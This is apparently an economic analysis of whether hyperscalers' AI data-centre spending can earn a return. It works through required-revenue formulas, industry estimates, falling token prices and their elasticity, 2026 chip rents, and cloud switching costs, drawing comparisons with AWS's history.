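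Jassy now expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS takes in about $49 billion in the last quarter of 2026, 40% growth would bring it to about $69 billion a year later, again above the bull case. He also thinks its annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would bring annual revenue to about $343 billion in 2028. AWS would then have to grow 43% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2031, or 14% a year to reach it by 2036.

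The columnist recalls the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s as a warning about such projections. WorldCom, a telephone company, told the market that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it by more than twelve in a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. By 2002, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused. Demand arrived roughly a decade later, after the builders had lost their money.

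AWS's results are better evidence than WorldCom's claim because Amazon reports revenue that customers have paid or owe, but they show only how much AWS sells, not whether its spending will earn a good return. The columnist associated the bull curve with good returns on $200 billion of spending in 2026. Amazon has since raised that year's planned spending to $220 billion and said that spending will be significantly higher in 2027.

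### How much revenue an investment needs

The revenue that an investment must bring in each year depends on four numbers:

R = C × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)] / m

R is the yearly revenue, C is the capital invested, r is the cost of capital, and n is the number of years the asset earns revenue. The cash margin m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as power and staff but before depreciation. The margin excludes depreciation because the part in square brackets already recovers the cost of the asset.

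That part is the same calculation a bank uses to set mortgage payments. For r = 10% and n = 6 years, it comes to 0.2296, so $100 of capital needs $22.96 of cash a year. The table shows how the payments work.

| Year | Capital still to recover | 10% return on it | Capital recovered | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $10.00 | $12.96 | $87.04 |
| 2 | $87.04 | $8.70 | $14.26 | $72.78 |
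| 3 | $72.78 | $7.28 | $15.68 | $57.10 |
| 4 | $57.10 | $5.71 | $17.25 | $39.85 |
| 5 | $39.85 | $3.99 | $18.97 | $20.88 |
| 6 | $20.88 | $2.09 | $20.87 | About $0 |

At an assumed cash margin of 60%, the owner needs about $38 of revenue a year for each $100 invested ($22.96 ÷ 0.6). At a margin of 50%, the owner needs $46. If the margin stays at 60% but the cost of capital is 15% instead of 10%, the figure is $44. If the cost of capital is 10% but the machines take a year to start earning, the owner has to recover $110 by then instead of $100, which raises the required revenue to $42 a year.

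The base case assumes that everything in an AI data centre lasts six years. Roughly a third of the cost is the building and its power supply, which may last 30 years. Accounting for this lowers the requirement to about $31. The requirement rises sharply if the chips last less than six years.

An owner whose revenue arrives later needs more of it in total, because investors want a return for waiting. If revenue starts at $12 a year and grows by 50% annually, the owner must take in $93 in the sixth year and $255 over all six years to earn exactly 10%. An owner with level revenue earns the same return on a total of $230.

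Amazon passes a rough version of this test so far. The $96.5 billion that AWS invested in 2025 would need to bring in about $37 billion of revenue a year, and AWS's run rate rose by about $52 billion in the year to September 2026. This comparison credits the 2025 investment with too much of the growth, since older capacity and software also contributed, but it also sets the required revenue too high, since some of the money went into buildings that will last for decades.

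Amazon's spending of $220 billion in 2026 would require about $84 billion of new yearly revenue. Spending another $250 billion in 2027, a plausible figure, would require a further $96 billion, for a total of $180 billion. If AWS grew 40% in both 2027 and 2028, its yearly revenue would rise by about $168 billion. That is roughly consistent with the spending plan, since some of Amazon's spending goes to robots and satellites. Growth of 20% a year would add only about $77 billion.

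### Estimates for the whole industry

Estimates of the industry's required revenue range from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars a year, mostly because they cover different amounts of investment. Dividing each estimate by the investment it covers makes them easier to compare.

| Estimate | Investment | Revenue needed a year | Per $100 invested | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $100 | $38 | $38 | 10% return, six years, 60% margin |
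| Tunguz | $431bn | $180bn | $42 | 5% borrowing cost, five years, 60% margin |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $1.2tn | $400–630bn | $33–53 | From breaking even to matching the firms' existing returns |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.73tn | About $475bn | $27 | 15% return on one year's average spending, five years for chips |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Nearly $9tn | $3.55tn | About $40 | 10% return, six years for equipment, 50% margin |

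Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, estimate that six companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in AI revenue. To earn a return on that spending, the companies would need $2.4–3.8 trillion over the next six years, including $520–850 billion next year.

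The most quoted result, the gap of nearly $1 trillion, is the least informative. In the invented example of two fast-growing providers, the good one had recovered 23% of its spending in cash after three years and the bad one 9%. The six companies' AI revenue is 23% of their spending, which at a 60% margin would be about 14% in cash. That is between the two providers' figures and doesn't clearly match either outcome.

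The argument based on required revenue is better. Cummings told Emily Peck that he expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, "but just not in this super-accelerated timeline" (*The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, 2026). He therefore disagrees with Jassy mainly about how soon the money will arrive. This is a serious disagreement because chips wear out or become obsolete while their owners wait.

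Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. It estimates that the same six companies would need about $1.42 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return on their AI spending in 2026 and 2027, according to 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. The figure is low because Goldman applies the 15% to the average year's spending of $863 billion, although the companies will spend $1.73 trillion over the two years. The resulting profit of about $130 billion a year is 7.5% of the full sum, or roughly 10% of the average value left after depreciation.

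Goldman also allows only about $34 billion a year for power, staff and maintenance, which implies a cash margin of about 93%, while Van Nieuwerburgh assumes 50%. A hyperscaler also pays for salespeople, engineers and research, without which AWS could not have sold its services. Goldman's framework is more useful as a floor, and Goldman presents it as an answer to investors who fear that returns could be negative. Just covering depreciation and running costs would take about $920 billion over the three years, according to 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. The calculation leaves out about $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on the companies' balance sheets.

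In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for a Brookings Institution conference, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that a data centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. He expects companies to invest $10.3 trillion in the US buildout by 2032, or about 3.6% of US output each year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms took during their booms. Early cloud spending was tiny by comparison, so the cloud's record can't be used to judge whether customers can absorb this much new capacity.

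His September model required $3.725 trillion of revenue a year once all the capacity was running. In October he lowered the investment figure to nearly $9 trillion and the revenue requirement to $3.55 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). With a margin of one-third instead of a half, the requirement would be $5.38 trillion.

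Goldman's hurdle is about $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt of capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh's is about $19 billion. Morgan Stanley estimates that a gigawatt of rented AI chips brings in about $23 billion a year, which exceeds both hurdles at present prices. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that today's prices reflect a shortage and don't show what customers will pay once the data centres now under construction open.

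Bain's estimate of $6 trillion a year is the highest and uses a different method. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) explains that Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes this should be about 25% of revenue. AWS's own ratio was close to that in 2023 but at least 50% in 2014, 2024 and 2025, so Bain's ratio is typical of a quiet year. On the base case, steady spending of $1.5 trillion a year would need about $3.4 trillion in annual revenue. Bain thinks today's consumer and business uses of AI could be worth up to $1.8 trillion by 2031, about half of even the base-case figure. It expects the rest of its $6 trillion to come from search, self-driving vehicles, robotics and new products such as medicines.

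Bernstein and Cummings found in October that several independent estimates put yearly AI revenue at $2.4–3.0 trillion by 2030. This agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic but weaker support for the conclusion, because estimates that use similar spending forecasts and formulas should give similar results.

Spending forecasts are also uncertain. Morgan Stanley expects four hyperscalers to spend about $2.4 trillion on data centres in 2026 and 2027, more than Goldman expects from six. In the base case, that spending would require over $900 billion of revenue a year, more than the $812 billion that Morgan Stanley expects all enterprises to spend on AI in 2027. These two annual figures are not directly comparable, because Google and Meta also use their data centres to sell advertising.

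In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from their spending. They calculate that investment on the scale projected through 2027 makes sense if the firms expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. The calculation helps measure how much executives are betting on AI, but it cannot show whether their expectations are correct.

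Many of the forecasters have something at stake. Investment banks earn fees when companies sell bonds and shares, and Morgan Stanley expects the four largest spenders to need $238 billion of new debt in 2026. Tunguz is a venture investor, and Bain advises companies on strategy. Bernstein and Cummings have publicly argued since October 2025 that AI is a bubble, and by their own account AI shares have risen more than 25% since then. These interests are a reason to check the forecasters' assumptions, most of which are stated openly.

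### Losses at the model developers

These hurdles apply to the companies that own the machines. A developer that rents them has no chips to pay off, but it must recover its training costs from a model that may stay popular for only a few months.

Optimists point out that Amazon and Uber also lost money for years before turning a profit. Bernstein and Cummings compared the figures and found that Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. These losses were more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. Google's cloud business lost 74 cents per dollar of revenue in 2018.

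Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, and its run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Peck reports, so last year's loss ratio no longer describes the company well. The ratio does show that a token seller can need far more outside money per dollar of sales than those earlier companies did. Neither developer has another profitable business to cover its losses.

### How much AI revenue the hyperscalers have

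Every estimate of the gap needs a figure for current AI revenue, but the companies publish only partial figures. AWS's $15 billion run rate dates from early 2026. In October, Amazon said that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that customers were using nearly 17 times as many tokens. The two multiples cover different groups of customers, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the change in price.

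AWS's total revenue allows a rough guess at how much AI contributes to it. Revenue grew by 18.5% in 2024. At that pace, the run rate would have reached about $157 billion by the third quarter of 2026, but it reached $184 billion. AI probably explains most of the $27 billion difference, directly or through the extra storage and databases that AI customers buy. The difference may understate AI's contribution, since AWS's growth in 2024 already included some AI.

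According to Tunguz, Microsoft's Azure grew 43% and Google Cloud 82%, against 37% for AWS in the second quarter. These rates cover ordinary computing as well as AI. In October, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported weaker growth than analysts expected, after spending more than $51 billion on property and equipment in one quarter (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

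Some of the revenue comes from companies that the hyperscalers finance. If Amazon invests $1 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on AWS, AWS reports $1 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid yet. Much of the hyperscalers' AI revenue appears to come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on continued investment, according to Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money* (2026). Bernstein and Cummings note that removing this circular revenue would raise the amount the companies still have to earn.

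Adding up revenue along the chain also overstates the total, because the developer and its cloud provider both record some of the same money from the insurer.

Estimates of current AI revenue therefore differ widely. Tunguz uses about $150 billion a year. Bernstein and Cummings's September figures imply about $180 billion for the six companies in 2026, while the broadest definition in their October comparison implies roughly $500 billion. To reach $2.4 trillion by 2030, AI revenue would have to grow sixteenfold from the lowest figure, or roughly 100% a year, but only about fivefold from the highest, or roughly 50% a year.

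## Falling prices and total revenue

AI revenue would have to grow by at least 50% a year to reach $2.4 trillion by 2030, even as the price of a token falls. In the mid-2010s, AWS cut its prices and its revenue still grew by more than 50% a year. Whether token sellers can repeat this depends on why AWS's revenue grew and on how much more people buy when tokens get cheaper.

### How economists measured AWS's prices

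Cloud prices are hard to track because the product keeps changing. If a provider replaces a machine that costs 10 cents an hour with one that has twice the memory at the same price, the price list doesn't change, but customers get more for their money. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) deals with this by estimating how much each feature of a machine adds to its price.

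They used the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, to recover the prices that AWS had posted in each quarter from 2009 to 2016. For EC2, AWS's computing service, they collected 4,079 prices covering 55 types of machine. They then compared each quarter with the next using this equation:

ln(price) = constant + effects of the machine's features + δ × D

D is 0 for a price from the earlier quarter and 1 for a price from the later one. Because the equation accounts for features including processor power, memory, disk space, operating system and location, δ measures how much the price of an equivalent machine changed between the two quarters. In the first quarter of 2014, for example, δ was −0.329, which means prices fell by 28%. Linking the quarterly changes gives a price index. Storage was simpler, because a terabyte in 2016 was much the same as a terabyte in 2009, so the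 economists followed the posted price for each volume of data.

The indexes cover only list prices for customers who made no commitment. AWS charged less to customers who paid in advance or bought in bulk. Byrne and colleagues suspect that many customers moved to these cheaper deals as they gained experience, so the prices they paid probably fell faster for a while than the indexes show. AWS doesn't publish how much of each product it sells, so a machine that hardly anyone rented counts as much in the indexes as a popular one.

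### The price cuts of 2014

The table gives the average yearly change in price for AWS's three basic products.

| AWS product | 2009 to 2013 | 2014 to 2016 | Largest cut in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | −5.1% | −10.5% | 28%, early 2014 |
| Database (from 2010) | −3.3% | −22.6% | 41%, spring 2014 |
| Storage | −12.1% | −25.1% | 7% to 65% depending on volume, early 2014 |

AWS kept its prices unchanged in most quarters and occasionally cut them sharply. Computing prices fell a lot at the start of 2014, but the fall is hard to see on the price list because AWS replaced most of its machine types with much better ones at roughly the same posted prices.

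The averages for computing may understate the fall in prices. The computing index fell from 77.95 at the end of 2013 to 48.72 at the end of 2016, which is 14.5% a year rather than 10.5%.

Byrne and colleagues suspect that competition sped up AWS's price cuts. Microsoft began posting its cloud prices online in early 2014, and Google did so late that year, after the largest cuts, so the timing fits Microsoft better. But AWS was also bringing in better machines at the time and might have lowered its prices without new rivals. Price data alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

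The cuts seem to have reduced AWS's profit at first, as its operating margin fell from 23% in the first quarter of 2014 to 17% in the fourth. AWS left its computing and storage prices unchanged throughout 2015, and its margin reached 28.5% by the end of that year. It cut computing prices by another 13% in early 2016, but its margin stayed between 25% and 30% from 2017 to 2023. AWS could therefore afford large price cuts, but only because its costs per unit also fell.

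### Why AWS's revenue grew anyway

Revenue is price times volume, so dividing revenue growth by the price change gives the growth in volume. AWS's revenue grew by 55% in 2016. If its prices fell by 10.5%, the calculation is:

1.55 ÷ 0.895 = 1.73

AWS therefore sold about 73% more computing than the year before, after adjusting for quality. If prices fell by 14.5%, the increase was 81%, and if all of AWS's prices had fallen as fast as its storage prices, its volume would have doubled.

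The price cuts do not explain all of this growth. For a 10.5% cut to raise volume by 73% on its own, price elasticity would have to be about five, which is implausibly high. The evidence from 2015 is even clearer, because AWS's revenue grew by 70% that year although computing and storage prices did not change between the second quarter of 2014 and the end of 2015.

Most of the growth came from customers who were moving to the cloud anyway. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that server sales to US companies fell by 11% a year from 2004 to 2016, as one would expect if companies were renting computers instead of buying them. Traffic through cloud data centres grew by 62% a year between 2010 and 2016, although that figure includes free services such as Gmail. AWS was also adding products that the three price indexes don't cover.

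Lower prices still helped, but only a little. A firm that could already save $600,000 a year by renting its computing for $400,000 would save only another $40,000 after a further 10% price cut, which might persuade a few more firms to move. The cloud precedent is therefore mainly evidence that revenue can grow despite falling prices when a large stock of existing work is ready to move. Token sellers have no such stock of computing to take over, because people now do much of the work they hope to win.

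### The price of a fixed level of ability

Token prices can also be compared at fixed quality, though this is harder because a model has no equivalent of memory or disk space. Demirer and colleagues used test scores instead. They collected the prices of several hundred models on OpenRouter, starting in July 2023, and matched them with an index that combines each model's results on eight benchmarks. They grouped the models by score and followed the lowest price in each group.

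The lowest price for models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. A thousandth of GPT-4's launch price of $30 per million input tokens is 3 cents. The lowest price halved about every ten weeks on average, while AWS's computing prices took seven years to halve once.

The 2026 version of the study, quoted at length in the blogger asator's post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, gives three reasons for the fall in prices. Developers can now reach the same ability with fewer parameters, so each answer takes less computation. Better chips and software have made that computation cheaper. Competition then pushes sellers to pass the savings on to customers.

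The thousandfold figure has limits because it follows the cheapest model with a given score, which may not be one that many companies would trust with their work. Some benchmark questions may also have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores of cheap models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and almost half of its tokens are used for programming. One author works for Amazon and two work for Microsoft, both of which sell tokens.

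Other estimates also show prices falling, but by different amounts. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied widely between tasks.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models by price instead of ability and finds that prices fall much more slowly. The table compares the half-lives of these prices, the time they take to halve, with the rates of decline for AWS.

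| Product | Time for the price to halve | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap models (under $0.50 per million input tokens) | 1.1 years | 47% |
| Mid-priced models ($0.50 to $5) | 1.55 years | 36% |
| Expensive models (over $5) | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| AWS storage, 2014 to 2016 | 2.4 years | 25% |
| AWS computing, 2014 to 2016 | 6.2 years | 10.5% |

Du's estimates rest on only 62 price records, and the fitted curves explain only 19% of the variation for cheap models and 31% for mid-priced ones. The study also counts GPT-4, at $30, as a mid-priced model, although it defines anything above $5 as expensive. Models that become cheap enough leave their price band, which hides part of the price decline.

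The result for expensive models still matters to a developer. The price of the best available model does not collapse the way the price of any given ability does, because developers keep launching new top models at high prices. Du also finds that prices began falling faster in May 2024, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model at 14 cents per million tokens and OpenAI launched a cheaper version of GPT-4. AWS similarly cut its prices in 2014, soon after a rival entered the market. The statistical test for the faster decline is weaker than it looks, however, because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then tested that date as if it had been picked in advance.

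### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Buyers can already pay far less than the leading developers charge. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with similar scores, context lengths and other features. In the 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, they put the gap at about 90%.

Developers of closed models tend to launch a model at one price and keep it there. Their prices, weighted by use, changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Many providers compete to run the same open-weight model, and some charge several times as much as others, partly because they generate text faster.

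Open-weight models have not won the whole market, even at a 90% discount. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the share at about 30%. Many buyers evidently think the more expensive models are worth the price, or find it hard to switch.

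If those buyers switched to open-weight models, revenue would fall sharply. Suppose closed models cost $1 per million tokens and open-weight models cost 10 cents. If buyers use open-weight models for 30 million of every 100 million tokens, they spend $70 on closed models and $3 on open-weight ones. If the open-weight share rose to 60%, total spending would fall from $73 to $46, or by 37%, even if prices and token use stayed the same.

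### What a price cut does to revenue

If buyers respond to a lower price with a constant elasticity, a simple formula gives the effect on revenue:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price of tokens multiplies the number sold by 2.14, so the seller's revenue rises by about 7% (0.5^(−0.1) ≈ 1.07).

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11, almost exactly that size. They compared providers running the same open-weight model, so that price varied but quality did not, and measured how many more tokens a provider sold when it charged less than the others. The estimate used 32,539 daily observations and allowed for speed, lasting differences between providers, and days when a model was popular everywhere. A simpler version that ignored differences in quality between models gave only 0.55.

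With a standard error of 0.22, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, and revenue could fall or rise sharply within that range.

| Price elasticity | Tokens sold after the price halves | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | −29% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | −19% |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 0% |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | +7% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | +41% |

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than 1.1. The estimate measures what happens when one provider undercuts the rest, so it includes customers who switched between sellers of the same model. If every provider cut its prices equally, customers would have no new reason to switch, and total usage would grow less. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts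 probably don't increase total spending in the short run.

Demirer and colleagues add that the long run could be different. Companies take months to decide where to use AI and to rebuild their software around it, so a price cut this year may bring in customers next year. They called their estimate preliminary in 2025, and the abstract of their 2026 article does not include it.

Aubakirova and colleagues found a far weaker link between price and use. Across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison is a poor measure of elasticity because better models usually cost more and also attract more customers, which hides the effect of price.

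A seller that cuts its price also has to run more machines to meet the added demand. Suppose a seller takes in $100 and spends $50 on computing. If it halves its price and elasticity is 1.1, its revenue rises to $107, but it has to generate 2.14 times as many tokens. If each token costs as much as before, computing also costs $107 and the seller keeps nothing. If the cost per token also halves, computing costs about $54 and the seller keeps $54, slightly more than the $50 it kept before. When elasticity is close to one, a price cut is worth making only if costs fall at about the same rate, or if the seller would otherwise lose its customers.

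### Buyers who move to better models

The elasticity estimate compares prices for the same model, so it misses the switch many buyers make to a better model when prices fall. On OpenRouter, the average price buyers paid stayed close to $1 per million prompt tokens throughout 2025, and the average for generated text moved between about $2 and $4. Over the same year, buyers shifted to much more capable models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the benchmark index in January and 0.44 by December.

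For example, a software company that buys 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million pays $100. If the price of that level of ability then falls by 90% and the company keeps the same model and workload, it pays $10. At an elasticity of 1.1, it would use 12.6 times as many tokens and pay $126. But if it moves to a new model that costs $1 per million and uses as many tokens as before, it still pays $100, so the seller loses no revenue even though demand for tokens hasn't grown.

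Anthropic's 2025 releases followed this pattern. It launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and use of the older model fell by about as much as use of the new one grew.

Cloud customers had much less reason than AI customers to keep paying the old price every year for a better version of the same thing. A customer whose new AWS machine did twice as much work could rent half as many machines and pay less. But ten answers from a weak AI model don't add up to one from a strong model, so a company that needs a strong model has to pay for it. Cloud customers did add databases and other services on top of basic computing, which helped AWS's revenue.

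Developers keep their revenue only if they train a better model before the old one becomes cheap everywhere. A leading model may keep its place for only a few months, whereas AWS could sell the same terabyte of storage for years.

Growth in usage doesn't make up for falling prices in every kind of work. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for work on search rankings, but only 17 cents for translation, where a cheaper model is usually good enough. Summarizing an insurer's accident files may be closer to translation. Each summary cost 25 cents at a leading model's list prices. It costs about half a cent with a small OpenAI model, now priced at 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The bill for 20,000 files a year falls from $5,000 to about $104, and the insurer won't have 48 times as many files to make up the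 difference. The seller keeps the $5,000 only if the insurer finds harder work for a stronger model, such as checking every claim for fraud.

### Prices during the 2026 shortage

In 2026, demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Phillips (2026) reported in late November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that chip rents had risen over the year while most token prices had fallen.

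| Price | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 chip, per hour, reported in June | $2.63 | $5.10 | +94% |
| Nvidia H100 chip, per hour on a one-year contract, reported in June | $1.70 | $2.35 | +38% |
| H100, per hour, early August to early September | $2.69 | $3.28 | +22% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, per million input tokens, 30 July | $1.00 | $0.20 | −80% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, per million input tokens, planned for 1 December | $2.00 | $4.00 | +100% |

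The June rents come from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese report on research by financial analysts. It also reports that capacity for rent without a contract had sold out, and that buyers of 1,000 chips were waiting 12 to 15 months for delivery. The September rents come from the trading platform Ornn, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Companies that could not get newer chips were renting the H100, a 2022 model, instead. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, then raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

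Rents are harder to measure than these figures suggest. In mid-October the average H100 deal on one index was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so figures from different sources can't be joined into one series. But each source that gives both earlier and later rents reports a rise. AWS's computing index never rose by more than 3.3% in any quarter from 2009 to 2016, so the cloud record from those years doesn't show how a provider does when its prices are going up.

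Token prices fell because developers were competing for customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the cuts and uses OpenAI's own chart to explain the company's reason. Without the 80% cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cost per task. No single price covers the whole market, but public indexes of token prices had dropped sharply by October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

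When chip rents rise, sellers can cut token prices only if each chip produces more tokens or they accept a thinner margin. If rent goes up by 38% and the token price halves, a seller needs 2.8 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Some sellers may have managed that with better software and fuller batches, and large developers with long contracts may not yet be paying the higher rents. Providers of open-weight models look more exposed to rising rents. Erdil found in 2025 that two of these models sold for less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so a rise in H100 rent from $2 to $3.28 an hour would use up most of the difference unless the providers' software also improved.

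So far the price cuts have brought in little extra revenue. Ramp, a business payments company, found that its customers' AI spending grew by only 1.5% across August and September, after growing 42% in July. Anthropic estimated in its IPO filing that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. These figures come from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, so they need checking against the originals.

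In November, use of paid tokens rose by 79%, the average price fell by 39%, and spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If lower prices caused all the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2. But use was already growing before prices fell. If it would have grown by 30% anyway, lower prices explain only a further 38% increase, and the elasticity was about 0.65.

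The average price also changed differently than in 2025, falling 39% in a month. In 2025 it barely moved because buyers kept switching to more expensive models. The fall suggests that buyers were either paying less for the same models or choosing cheaper ones, but this is only one month and the trend could reverse.

Google's planned price increases would be a useful test of how buyers respond. Google is scheduled to double its Gemini 4 prices on 1 December and the prices of some of its cheaper Flash models on 1 January 2027, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese site that tracks official price lists. At an elasticity of 1.1, doubling a price lowers revenue by 7%, so Google would gain revenue only if its customers are less sensitive to price than that. It might still profit from the higher prices if it is short of chips and would rather use them for customers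 who pay more.

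## Switching costs

If Google doubled the price of Gemini, its customers could move to another developer's model, and how many did so would depend on their switching costs. Cloud customers almost never leave their provider. If token buyers turn out to switch as rarely, developers can expect steadier profits than the fall in token prices suggests.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the basic theory of switching costs in the 1980s and 1990s and later surveyed it with Joseph Farrell. A supplier gains power over customers once they would lose something by leaving. Suppliers anticipate this, so they compete hard for new customers, sometimes selling at a loss, and charge more once those customers are locked in. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models lock-in to AI suppliers, calls this pattern "invest then harvest" and traces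 it to a 1988 paper by Farrell and Carl Shapiro.

Suppose two suppliers each spend $100 a year to serve a customer, and a customer who changes supplier loses $30 in time and disruption. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to $130, because a rival's $100 offer would cost the customer $130 in all. Both suppliers want that extra $30, so in the first year they bid the price down to $70. Ignoring interest, the customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as without any switching cost.

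| Case | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Supplier's profit over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $30 switching cost, strong competition for new customers | $70 | $130 | $0 |
| $30 switching cost, weak competition for new customers | $100 | $130 | $30 |
| As in the second case, but the rival's product becomes worth $20 more in year 2 | $70 | $110 | −$20 |
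| As in the second case, but the rival's product becomes worth $50 more in year 2 | $70 | Customer leaves | −$30 |

Lock-in therefore doesn't guarantee a profit. It lets a supplier earn more later, but the supplier may already have given that money away to win the customer. In the last two cases, neither supplier expected the improvement. To keep a customer who could switch to a product worth $50 more, the supplier would have to charge $80, which is less than its costs. It therefore lets the customer go and never recovers its first-year loss.

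Faster market growth gives a supplier more reason to invest in new customers instead of harvesting existing ones. Suppose a supplier must charge everyone the same price and has 100 existing customers. At $130 it earns $3,000 from them and wins no newcomers. At $99 it loses $1 on every customer but wins the newcomers, each worth $30 next year. With 50 newcomers, harvesting is better. With 500, the low price is better because it loses $600 now but brings in $15,000 next year. Low token prices in a fast-growing market are consistent with developers expecting to harvest later, though competition would also produce them.

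### What keeps cloud customers in place

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with the same provider after ten years. Customers add a second provider more often than they switch, but few small and medium-sized firms do so, and large firms that do usually still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

Contented customers also stay with their provider, so a low switching rate doesn't prove that switching is expensive. The CMA's case is stronger because many customers told it that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits. The CMA then looked at where those costs came from.

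**Stored data.** Cloud providers have charged customers egress fees to move data out. At a hypothetical fee of 5 cents per gigabyte, a firm with 500 terabytes would pay $25,000 to leave. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that is two and a half months of its storage bill, which is annoying but affordable. The fee does more harm to a firm that keeps its records in one cloud and analyses them in another, because it pays every time the data moves. Moving 100 terabytes a month would add $5,000, or half its storage bill, to its monthly costs. The CMA found that egress fees are highest relative to total spending for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. The fees also give rivals less reason to compete for those customers.

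**Interfaces and skills.** A program written for one provider's database may not work with a rival's, so the customer has to rewrite and retest it. Customers also struggle to compare or combine services with different features, and sending data between clouds adds delay. Staff who have spent years learning one provider's tools can't apply everything they know to another's.

Many customers get committed-spend discounts, which are lower prices in return for promising to spend a minimum amount. Suppose a firm uses $1 million of services a year at list prices and gets 10% off everything by promising to spend $900,000. If it moves work worth $300,000 to a rival, it falls short of the promise and pays the full list price of $700,000 for the rest. The rival must then charge less than $200,000, a third below list price, before the firm saves anything. The CMA accepted that these discounts influence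 where customers place their work, but found that rivals could profitably compete against them, so the discounts did not harm competition in their current form.

Many firms run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database, on rented machines. For some of these products, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers also couldn't move their existing licences to AWS or Google. Customers used some of the products disproportionately on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which the CMA attributed at least partly to the licensing terms.

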